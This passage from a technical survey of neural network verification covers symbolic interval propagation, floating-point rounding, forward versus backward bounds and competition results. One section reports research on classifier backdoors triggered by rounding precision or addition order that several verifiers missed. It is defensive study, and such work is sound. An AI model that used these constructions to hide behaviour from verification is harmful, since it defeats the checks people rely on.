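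Paulsen and Wang measured the two ideas separately on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The figures are the average bound that one pass could guarantee on the difference between the two networks, so smaller is better.

| Largest pixel change | ReluDiff with Neurify's bounds | Sloped bounds only | Fresh variables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
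| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

With changes of up to 8, fresh variables barely tighten the bound on their own, but they nearly halve it when added to the sloped bounds. The likely reason is that ReluDiff uses constant bounds at unstable neurons, which remove every variable, so a variable lasts only through stable neurons. A sloped bound keeps the variable and only scales it down.

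On the ACAS Xu networks, with a permitted difference of 0.01, NeuroDiff finished 138 of 143 tasks and the improved ReluDiff finished 91, going by the results table. (The paper's text puts the gain at 53 tasks, but the table gives 47.)

### Why too many fresh variables loosen the bounds

If every unstable neuron had its own variable, a variable's stored bounds could contain earlier variables, whose bounds could contain still earlier ones, and the tool would have to substitute through the whole chain each time it concretized a bound. NeuroDiff avoids this by writing the bounds of every variable in terms of the inputs alone, but as a result, introducing a new variable eliminates the earlier ones.

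The network that subtracts two copies of max(0, n − ¼) shows the effect. With no fresh variables, Neurify's two functions gave [−11/16, 11/16].

If n has its own variable s, with bounds ½x and ½x + ½, then both later neurons have the pre-activation s − ¼, which lies in [−¾, ¾]. Each output therefore lies between ½s − ⅛ and ½s + ¼. Subtracting one output from the other cancels s, so the difference lies in [−3/8, 3/8].

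Suppose the two later neurons also get variables. Their stored bounds may contain only x, so the tool replaces s with its lower function in the lower bound and its upper function in the upper bound, which gives ¼x − ⅛ and ¼x + ½. The difference of the two new variables now ranges over [−5/8, 5/8], because one copy uses n's upper line and the other uses its lower line. Adding these two variables therefore brings back most of the error that the first variable removed.

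Every variable also adds a column to the matrices, so Paulsen and Wang limit the number. They give variables to the earliest unstable neurons, whose errors have the most layers in which to grow, up to a total of

N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + …,

where N₁ is the number of unstable neurons in the first layer, N₂ the number in the second, and so on. This rule can still defeat itself. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, it would allow 122 variables, enough for the first two layers and part of the third. But once every neuron in the second layer has a variable, none of the first layer's variables is left to cancel further on.

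### DPNeurifyFV

*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* describes DPNeurifyFV, a tool that introduces variables more sparingly. In the main experiment, it introduced at most 20 in total, and for at most half of the neurons in any layer, not counting those that are always off. Within each layer, it favours unstable neurons with the widest numerical range, since using both bounds of such a neuron at once loses the most precision. It introduces no variables in the last hidden layer, because they would have no later layer in which to cancel.

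A test on one ACAS Xu network and the distant-intruder property supports limiting the number of variables added per layer. With NeuroDiff's rule, the first variables tightened the upper bound from a single pass, but adding more eventually made it much looser. With a lower limit per layer, the bound did not loosen in this way, even when the total number of variables was large.

Fresh variables also allow the upper and lower lines to have different slopes, which error-based propagation cannot use. DPNeurifyFV keeps Neurify's upper line but uses either 0 or z as the lower line, whichever encloses less area. Like Neurify, it relaxes the two functions separately. Working backwards, as Fast-Lin does, would also allow different slopes, but it takes many more passes in a deep network.

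DPNeurifyFV refines its bounds by splitting an input's interval in half. It picks the input with the largest effect on the bounds of all the unstable neurons, whereas ReluVal picks the one with the largest effect on the output. DPNeurifyFV also looks for a counterexample by testing the corner of the input box where the output's symbolic upper bound is largest, which concretization has already identified.

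With these changes, a smaller box can produce looser bounds. Halving an input's interval may change which lower line a neuron uses or which neurons get variables, and terms may then cancel less well. DPNeurifyFV therefore passes each box's bounds on to its two halves and replaces them only with tighter ones.

The test covered the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, for 180 tasks, each limited to 60 seconds on a single thread. The table includes versions of the tool with one feature changed, as well as two other verifiers. One of those verifiers, nnenum, had scored highest on ACAS Xu in the 2021 verification competition.

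| Tool or version | Tasks solved | Seconds on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 52.7 |
| Trying the midpoint for counterexamples | 178 | 66.3 |
| NeuroDiff's rule for choosing variables | 178 | 76.4 |
| Without the new rule for halving inputs | 177 | 345.8 |
| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.9 |
| ZoPE | 176 | 205.9 |
| nnenum | 175 | 1,048.2 |

Removing the fresh variables hurt performance by far the most. The tool solved nine fewer tasks and took 26 times as long on those it did solve, excluding time spent on unsolved tasks. With five inputs, 20 fresh variables raise the storage per neuron from 12 numbers to as many as 52, so each pass takes longer. The tighter bounds more than offset this extra time by reducing the number of boxes.

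The choice of which neurons get variables mattered much less, at least on these tasks. NeuroDiff's rule solved just as many and took less than 50% longer. The experiment did not include an error-based version of the same tool, so it does not show whether 20 well-chosen variables are better than a complete record of the errors. An ACAS Xu network is also a favourable case for a tool that halves inputs. On images, the extra columns would add little to the 784 for the inputs, but halving would run into the same difficulty as in ReluVal.

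## Floating-point rounding and what the bounds guarantee

The soundness proofs for all of these methods assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with floating-point numbers. A 32-bit float (single precision) has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. A 64-bit float (double precision) has 53, or about sixteen. If the result of an addition or multiplication needs more digits, the computer rounds it to a nearby float. If rounding puts an upper bound slightly below its exact value, the bound may exclude an output that the network can produce.

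Wang and colleagues give an example in the ReluVal paper. A neuron's output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002], but the computer keeps only seven decimal places, so both ends become 0. The next layer multiplies by 1,000, so the correct interval becomes [0.00001, 0.00002], but the computed one stays [0, 0], which contains none of the possible values.

The example is simplified, because a real 32-bit float can hold 0.00000001 to about seven significant digits. The loss happens when a much larger number is added. Floats just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so adding 1 to either end of the interval gives exactly 1. Subtracting 1 again leaves 0, and multiplying by 1,000 still gives 0.

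Rounding can cause false alarms as well as false proofs. Reluplex reported false counterexamples to φ2 on two ACAS Xu networks, 4_2 and 5_3. According to Wang and colleagues, it also stopped early on them. Running the network on a false counterexample reveals the mistake, but a false proof is harder to notice because the verifier returns no input to test.

### Rounding numbers outward

Outward rounding is a standard remedy for numerical bounds. IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, lets a program choose the direction of rounding. If the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, its interval always contains the exact one. In the example, adding 1 to [0.00000001, 0.00000002] then gives a lower end of 1 and an upper end of about 1.00000012. After subtracting 1 and multiplying by 1,000, the interval is roughly [0, 0.00012], which is sound but about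 twelve times as wide as the correct interval.

Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, uses these rules to analyse aircraft software. The rules assume the worst rounding at every step, so they hold whichever direction the program rounds. The analysis can safely use a less precise number format than the program, but not a more precise one, because it might miss some of the program's rounding errors. Plain intervals in 32 bits can therefore cover a network that runs in 64 bits and adds in the same order, but not one that runs in 16 bits.

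### Rounding linear functions

The upper function of a symbolic interval must be high enough at every point of the input box, and rounding its coefficients up does not ensure this. A larger coefficient raises the function where the input is positive but lowers it where the input is negative. Suppose Eq_up is x/3, with x between −1 and 1, and the computer keeps two decimal places. Rounding down gives 0.33x, which is too low at x = 1. Rounding up gives 0.34x, which is too low at x = −1, where it equals −0.34 instead of −1/3.

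The problem does not arise if no input can be negative. A verifier can ensure this for any box by measuring each input from its lower limit. It can then round every number in Eq_up upward and every number in Eq_low downward.

Miné's method also works for inputs of either sign. It replaces each coefficient with an interval whose ends are rounded outward, so x/3 becomes [0.33, 0.34]x. Miné's later paper, *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, proves that adding such functions and multiplying them by constants is sound. Interval coefficients take twice as many numbers to store, and terms no longer cancel completely. For example, subtracting [0.33, 0.34]x from itself leaves [−0.01, 0.01]x.

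With real floats, the remainder is tiny. In Miné's example, a program computes x − 0.25x in 32 bits, and the coefficient of x lies between 0.749… and 0.750…. The function also has a constant term between about −10⁻³⁸ and 10⁻³⁸, which accounts for results too small to store. Miné adds an error term for each of the program's operations, so the result covers the program's rounding as well as the analyser's.

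Another option is to keep single-number coefficients and allow for their errors in the constant term. Let m be any number in a coefficient's interval, and let r be the distance from m to the farther end. Using m as the coefficient changes the function by at most r·|x|. The verifier can therefore add r times the largest possible |x| to the constant of Eq_up and subtract the same amount from the constant of Eq_low, rounding outward. For x/3, taking m = 0.335 gives r = 0.005 and an upper function of 0.335x + 0.005. This equals 0.34 at x = 1 and −0.33 at x = −1, so it is above x/3 at both ends.

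Miné proposed a conversion of this kind, with the midpoint as m, but had not yet tested it. The conversion suits symbolic intervals because it adds no coefficients, but the allowance no longer depends on x, so it cannot cancel in later layers.

### What ReluVal and Neurify do

According to the ReluVal paper, the tool rounds every new interval outward, including symbolic ones. Wang and colleagues used 32-bit floats, which they found precise enough for the ACAS Xu properties. They do not explain how they round the coefficients. The Neurify paper describes outward rounding after every floating-point computation, also with 32-bit floats. Like ReluVal, Neurify uses OpenBLAS for its matrix products.

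The 2019 thesis behind Henriksen and Lomuscio's VeriNet describes Neurify's code differently. According to the thesis, outward rounding is optional and applies only when the program concretizes a symbolic function. The matrix products that compute the coefficients use ordinary rounding, since libraries like OpenBLAS usually offer nothing else. The thesis concludes that the option does not guarantee correct bounds. VeriNet has the same option and limitation. The thesis does not cover rounding in ReluVal's code.

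Ordinary rounding errors go in both directions and tend to cancel. According to the thesis, it is therefore reasonable to assume that partial outward rounding solves much of the problem, while rounding everything outward could make the bounds too loose to use. For the digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, one matrix product takes about 200 million multiplications. If each were wrong by 10⁻⁸ in the same direction, the errors would add up to about 2.

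That estimate is too high for a single neuron, because computing its function takes only one in 512 of those multiplications. If the inputs are at most 1, the neuron's error is about 0.004. The total could reach 2 only if the next layer added the errors of all 512 neurons with weights of size 1.

A verifier can also get sound coefficients from an ordinary matrix library by adding an allowance for rounding error to the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to the nearest float changes a result by at most one part in 2²⁴, unless the result is too small or too large for the format. A sum of n products is therefore wrong by at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the library adds them in. A second matrix product, of the matrices' absolute values, gives this limit for every coefficient. For a neuron with 50 inputs, the limit is about three millionths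 of the sum of absolute values.

Even if Neurify's symbolic functions were sound, a rounding error in its linear-programming solver could still cause a false proof. ReluVal avoids this risk because it uses no solver. The thesis's proof that VeriNet is sound assumes that VeriNet's solver is sound.

### Networks that add in another order

A verifier that accounts correctly for its own rounding may still prove a statement only about the network in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, and its output can depend on the order of its additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output the network can produce when deployed. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

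Their proofs need only a neuron that adds constants. Let ω be 2⁵³, the point from which 64-bit floats are 2 apart, so that ω + 1 rounds to ω. The neuron adds 512 ones, ω and −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first and −ω last, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that uses outward rounding and adds from left to right never has to round, so it reports [512, 512] and misses the 0 that a different order can produce.

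Szász and colleagues prove that if a network may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some order, interval arithmetic misses a possible output. The lower bound is safe if the verifier adds in the order that gives the lowest result, and the upper bound is safe if it adds in the order that gives the highest. But adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

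Symbolic bounds do not help, because the inputs to this neuron are constants. A symbolic method finds the correct expression, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, but to concretize it, the verifier must add the constants in its own order, which is interval arithmetic again. Szász and colleagues give a separate proof for zonotopes, because the implementations widen the intervals slightly using a technique from Miné. The argument about symbolic bounds would also apply to ReluVal and Neurify, even if they rounded outward at every step.

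### Backdoors that verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues also built networks to exploit this gap. They started from a digit classifier with the same layer sizes as the 4,804-ReLU network in Neurify's tests and added a neuron that computes one of the sums below. An unusual result activates a backdoor that cuts the network's accuracy from 98.11 to 0.11 percent.

They made two networks that react to precision and three that react to the order of addition. They ran the last three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They tested eight verifiers on the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, making ten verifier configurations in total. ReluVal and Neurify were not tested.

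| Backdoor | Sum | Result that activates it | Environments where it was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0 or 1, depending on the version | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | anything but 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 times 2/512, then ω − ω | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
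| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Small changes in the computing environment activated a backdoor. When run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the Order1 network was 98.11 percent accurate on batches of ten images but only 0.11 percent accurate on single images.

A verifier counted as having found a backdoor only if it certified none of the first 100 test images as robust. Order1 was the easiest to find because its exact sum, 15, activates the backdoor even without rounding. The exact sums of Order2 and Order3 are 2 and 512, so only rounding can activate these two. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono found Order2, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck, such as wider intervals or a different order of addition. The verifiers missed Order3, whose backdoor could be active but never was in the eight environments.

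In the precision test, the 32-bit configuration of β-CROWN also missed a backdoor that is active when the sum is 1. This seems to be a more basic failure, because 1 is the exact sum and a theoretically sound verifier should have found the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues deliberately gave these networks huge weights that cancel. The experiment shows that someone who supplies a network can hide behaviour from a verifier, but it does not measure how often proofs fail for ordinary trained networks.

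Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they note that bound propagation would be practically sound if the network always added in one known order and the verifier used the same order, precision and rounding. The allowance for sums described above does not require a known order. For Order3 in 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance is about 1,026, which widens the interval from [512, 512] to about [−514, 1,538], a range that includes 0. The allowance depends on the least precise format in use, so the verifier would still have to know that format. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

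*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes GPUPoly, a verifier whose certificates account for rounding errors both in the verifier itself and in the running network. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results, and proposes JET, a solver that uses sound interval arithmetic on GPUs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives examples of robustness guarantees that hold in real arithmetic but fail when the network runs in floating point. The worst failures occur in 16-bit arithmetic.

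## Symbolic intervals in later verifiers

Many verifiers after 2018 kept the central idea of ReluVal and Neurify, bounding each neuron by linear functions. The most successful ones compute these functions backward, from the outputs to the inputs. Forward propagation is now used mainly in tools for networks with few inputs and as an auxiliary step in other methods.

### What later tools took over

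Liu and colleagues published their survey together with NeuralVerification.jl, a library of teaching implementations written in Julia, a programming language they chose for its readability. They group ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet with Fast-Lin under "search and reachability", their category for methods that combine bounds on the outputs with a search for violations. They warn that their code may differ slightly from the original tools, and they do not consider floating-point errors.

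Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses linear bounds to reduce the number of case splits in its solver. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calls this symbolic bound tightening and names two variants, symbolic intervals and DeepPoly. DeepPoly works backwards through the network's layers and is now Marabou's default.

Symbolic intervals still have a smaller role in the new method that Shmuel and Katz added to Marabou. The method selects two or three unstable neurons and derives inequalities that relate them, which can exclude combinations of values that separate bounds allow. A linear-programming solver then uses these inequalities to tighten all the bounds. Before this last step, the method chooses a slope for each neuron's lower line. It uses symbolic intervals to write bounds on the outputs as linear functions of the inputs, then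 adjusts the slopes to minimise the volume of the input region that these functions define.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with the new method as its first bounding step. The test did not measure the contributions of symbolic intervals and the joint inequalities separately.

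ReluDiff and NeuroDiff used forward propagation to bound the difference between two networks. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has since included questions about several networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describes a new file format in which one property can refer to more than one network. It also lists a new benchmark called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which, judging by its name, compares networks of the same shape. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances in this benchmark, and only three other tools solved any.

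α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. The library's forward mode carries linear functions of the inputs from layer to layer, as Neurify does, but α,β-CROWN mainly uses the backward mode, CROWN, which grew out of Fast-Lin.

### One product, two orders of multiplication

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and each unstable ReLU is replaced by a line. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of these lines. Apart from the constant term, the output is then bounded by the linear function with coefficients

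W₃ Λ₂ W₂ Λ₁ W₁.

Forward propagation multiplies the matrices from right to left, starting with W₁, so each intermediate result has one column per input. Back-substitution starts with W₃ and works from left to right, which gives each intermediate result one row per output.

Forward propagation and back-substitution give the same coefficients if every neuron's upper and lower lines are parallel. Otherwise, the verifier must choose a line for each neuron by the sign of a coefficient. Back-substitution adds up all the paths from a neuron to the output before choosing its line, which is why Fast-Lin got exactly 0 for b − c, the difference of two identical neurons.

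The verifier needs the range of every neuron in the second hidden layer before it can choose the slopes in Λ₂. Forward propagation computes these ranges as it goes, but back-substitution needs a separate pass for each hidden layer, starting at that layer and ending at the inputs.

### What each direction costs

Take a fully connected network with d inputs, L hidden layers of w neurons each, and o outputs. A forward pass with two functions per neuron takes

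2(d + 1)·((L − 1)w² + ow)

multiplications, not counting concretization or the scaling by slopes. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are already known, back-substitution from the outputs takes

2o·((L − 1)w² + dw).

The formulas are nearly mirror images, with d + 1 and o trading places. Computing the ranges of all the hidden neurons by back-substitution adds

2(L − 1)w²d + (L − 1)(L − 2)w³.

The last term grows with the square of the depth, because the pass for each layer goes through all the layers before it. In *SoK*, a survey of robustness methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) report that the computation for linear bounds is proportional to lw³ for a network of depth l and width w, compared with lw² for plain intervals. The forward formula matches the lw³ figure if the network has about as many inputs as neurons per layer. Separate backward passes for every layer add another factor of l.

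The effect appears in the ACAS Xu network and the digit classifier from the ReluVal paper, and in a VNN-COMP classifier for small colour photographs, which has seven hidden layers of 250 neurons.

| | ACAS Xu | Digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Forward, all neurons | 153,000 | 420 million | 2,320 million |
| Backward, all neurons | 2,752,500 | 424 million | 2,796 million |
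| Backward, outputs only | 127,500 | 13 million | 23 million |

In this table, back-substitution never takes fewer multiplications than the forward pass for a single analysis of a whole network. On ACAS Xu it takes 18 times as many. On the two image classifiers the totals are similar, because most multiplications in either direction involve matrices as wide as the image. When a verifier only has to update the outputs, back-substitution takes about 32 times fewer multiplications than a forward pass for the digits and about 100 times fewer for the photographs.

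How often a verifier can reuse neuron ranges depends on how it splits the problem. Halving an input's range shrinks the input box to tighten every neuron's range, so the verifier has to recompute them all. With five inputs, a forward pass does this quickly for each of thousands of boxes. Splitting on a neuron leaves the box unchanged, so the earlier ranges remain valid and the verifier can reuse them and update only the outputs. Halving inputs is impractical for images, so image verifiers split on neurons, which suits a backward method better.

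The backward direction also uses less memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Storing two linear functions of the inputs for every hidden neuron would take about 8.6 GB per box in 32-bit numbers, while the coefficients for back-substitution from one output take about 2 MB. A graphics processor can therefore work on many subproblems at once, and auto_LiRPA handles up to hundreds of thousands in one batch.

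A verifier could avoid slow backward passes by using plain intervals for the hidden neurons' ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did this for some of the hidden neurons in a version that split the computation between two processors, and they measured the effect on the output bounds. The networks had 256 neurons per layer, and the inputs could change by up to 0.02. With two layers, the output bounds matched those of the full backward method except for rounding. With four layers they were looser by 2.5 to 5.6, and with six layers by 750 or more. Deep networks therefore need tighter ranges for their hidden neurons than plain intervals provide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test symbolic intervals as a source of those ranges.

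### Adjustable slopes and splits without a solver

α,β-CROWN adds two sets of adjustable numbers to back-substitution. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines at unstable neurons. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the tool can improve the slopes by following gradients and stop at any time with a sound bound.

The network max(0, n − ¼), with n = max(0, x) and x between −1 and 1, shows the benefit. Its true range is [0, ¾], but Fast-Lin gives [−3/8, ¾] because it fixes both lower slopes at ½. If both lower slopes are 0 instead, n is at least 0, so n − ¼ lies in [−¼, ¾] and the output lies between 0 and ¾n. Since n is at most 1, this gives the exact range, [0, ¾]. Back-substitution with these slopes still gives exactly 0 for b − c, because n cancels before the verifier chooses a line. None of the forward methods with sloped bounds in the previous examples was exact on both networks.

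After a verifier splits on a neuron, its bounds should use the condition on that neuron's sign. Neurify used a linear-programming solver for this. β-CROWN instead multiplies the condition by a value β and adds the result to the function it has to bound. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who helped create ReluVal and Neurify, also helped develop β-CROWN.

Take the earlier example x − max(0, 3x − 1), with x between 0 and 1. In the inactive case the output is x, and 3x − 1 is at most 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product −β(3x − 1) is therefore at least 0, and

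x ≤ x − β(3x − 1).

With β = 1/3 the right-hand side is the constant 1/3. In the active case the output is 1 − 2x, and 3x − 1 is at least 0, so

1 − 2x ≤ 1 − 2x + β(3x − 1).

With β = 2/3 this is also 1/3. Both bounds equal the true maximum, which Neurify could reach only by solving a linear program for each case. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound in exact arithmetic, and a poor value only makes it looser. The tool can search for good values in thousands of cases at once, using matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly.

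ReluVal's splitting rule is still used. In an ACAS Xu example, MathWorks configures α,β-CROWN to split the input box and bound each piece with adjustable slopes.

### Forward and backward tools in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the best recent measurements. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later.

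α,β-CROWN won in both years. Second in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several kinds of bounds, including adjustable slopes. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

None of the 13 tools in 2026 is described as using symbolic intervals for its bounds, and Marabou did not take part. The most similar are PyRAT and CORA, which propagate zonotopes forward through the network, much as error-based symbolic interval propagation does. Three other tools, nnenum, NNV and n2v, use star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set writes each neuron's value as a linear function of shared symbols, but it can also restrict the symbols with linear inequalities. It can store a split on a neuron as one more inequality, much as Neurify did, though finding a neuron's exact range then requires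 solving a linear program.

The results allow a rough comparison of forward and backward methods. The table gives the number of properties each tool proved on three benchmarks. ACAS Xu has 139 properties that hold. The CORA benchmark, named after the tool, uses fully connected image classifiers, including the 3,072-input network from the cost table. CIFAR-100 uses much larger convolutional networks.

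| Tool | Bounds | ACAS Xu | CORA benchmark | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | backward | 139 | 25 | 127 |
| PyRAT | forward zonotopes | 139 | 24 | 88 |
| CORA | forward zonotopes | 137 | 21 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | backward, no splitting | 54 | 21 | 0 |
| Agate | plain intervals, input splitting | 85 | 0 | not entered |

All five tools ran on equal-cost machines, and the first three chose the same type, with a graphics processor. The forward tools match α,β-CROWN on five inputs and come close on the fully connected image classifiers, where the multiplication counts for whole networks are also similar. They fall well behind on CIFAR-100. (CORA is missing from the CIFAR-100 results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance.)

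The tools differ in many ways besides the direction of their bounds, so the table does not show how much of the gap is due to direction alone. The CIFAR-100 benchmark may also favour α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed it. They removed the images that an ordinary CROWN pass could already verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing there.

Agate halves inputs as ReluVal does but bounds each box with plain intervals instead of symbolic ones, so it is an unintended test of ReluVal's main idea. Even with a graphics processor, it proved only 85 of the 139 properties on ACAS Xu. A bug made its counterexamples invalid but did not affect its proofs. SuperSimple's backward bounds alone proved only 54 properties, which shows the value of splitting.

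Image networks remain difficult for the winner as well. The proposer of another 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness tasks for networks trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per task, the verifier left 2,994 tasks unsolved, including 14 percent of the tasks for one network.

### ACAS Xu in 2018 and in 2026

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds. In 2018, φ7 took Neurify 564 seconds and φ9 took 921 seconds, so it would have missed this limit on both. ReluVal took hours.

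The totals for the two years are hard to compare because the property sets differ. The competition uses φ1 to φ10 and checks the first four on all 45 networks. Wang and colleagues left out some networks for φ2 to φ4 and added five properties of their own. The distant-intruder property, φ1, allows the best comparison because both years cover all 45 networks. In the competition's list of times, the first 45 ACAS Xu instances are all proofs and almost certainly belong to φ1. Adding up their times gives the following totals.

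| Tool | Year | Hardware | Seconds for φ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 2018 | several processor cores | 14,603 |
| Neurify | 2018 | several processor cores | 459 |
| nnenum | 2026 | 64 virtual processor cores | about 490 |
| CORA | 2026 | 32 virtual cores and a graphics processor | about 210 |
| Vibecheck | 2026 | 32 virtual cores and a graphics processor | about 190 |
| PyRAT | 2026 | 32 virtual cores and a graphics processor | about 73 |

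α,β-CROWN typically needed about 2 seconds per network, close to PyRAT's average of 1.6. Agate finished only three of the 45 proofs, in 38 to 97 seconds each, where PyRAT took just over one second.

PyRAT was thus about 200 times faster than ReluVal on φ1 but only about six times faster than Neurify, even with a graphics processor and eight more years of hardware development. nnenum, the only 2026 tool in the table without a graphics processor, was no faster than Neurify. The 2026 times also seem to exclude start-up time, because the organisers measured 7.5 seconds for PyRAT's start-up alone. Adding this to each of the 45 runs would raise PyRAT's total to about 410 seconds.

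Neither ReluVal nor Neurify has run on the 2026 machines, so it is unknown how much of the remaining difference comes from better algorithms. DPNeurifyFV provides the strongest evidence that symbolic intervals can still compete on such networks. It solved all but two of its 180 tasks on a single processor thread, with a time limit about half the competition's. The 2026 leaders have a clear advantage only on those two tasks.
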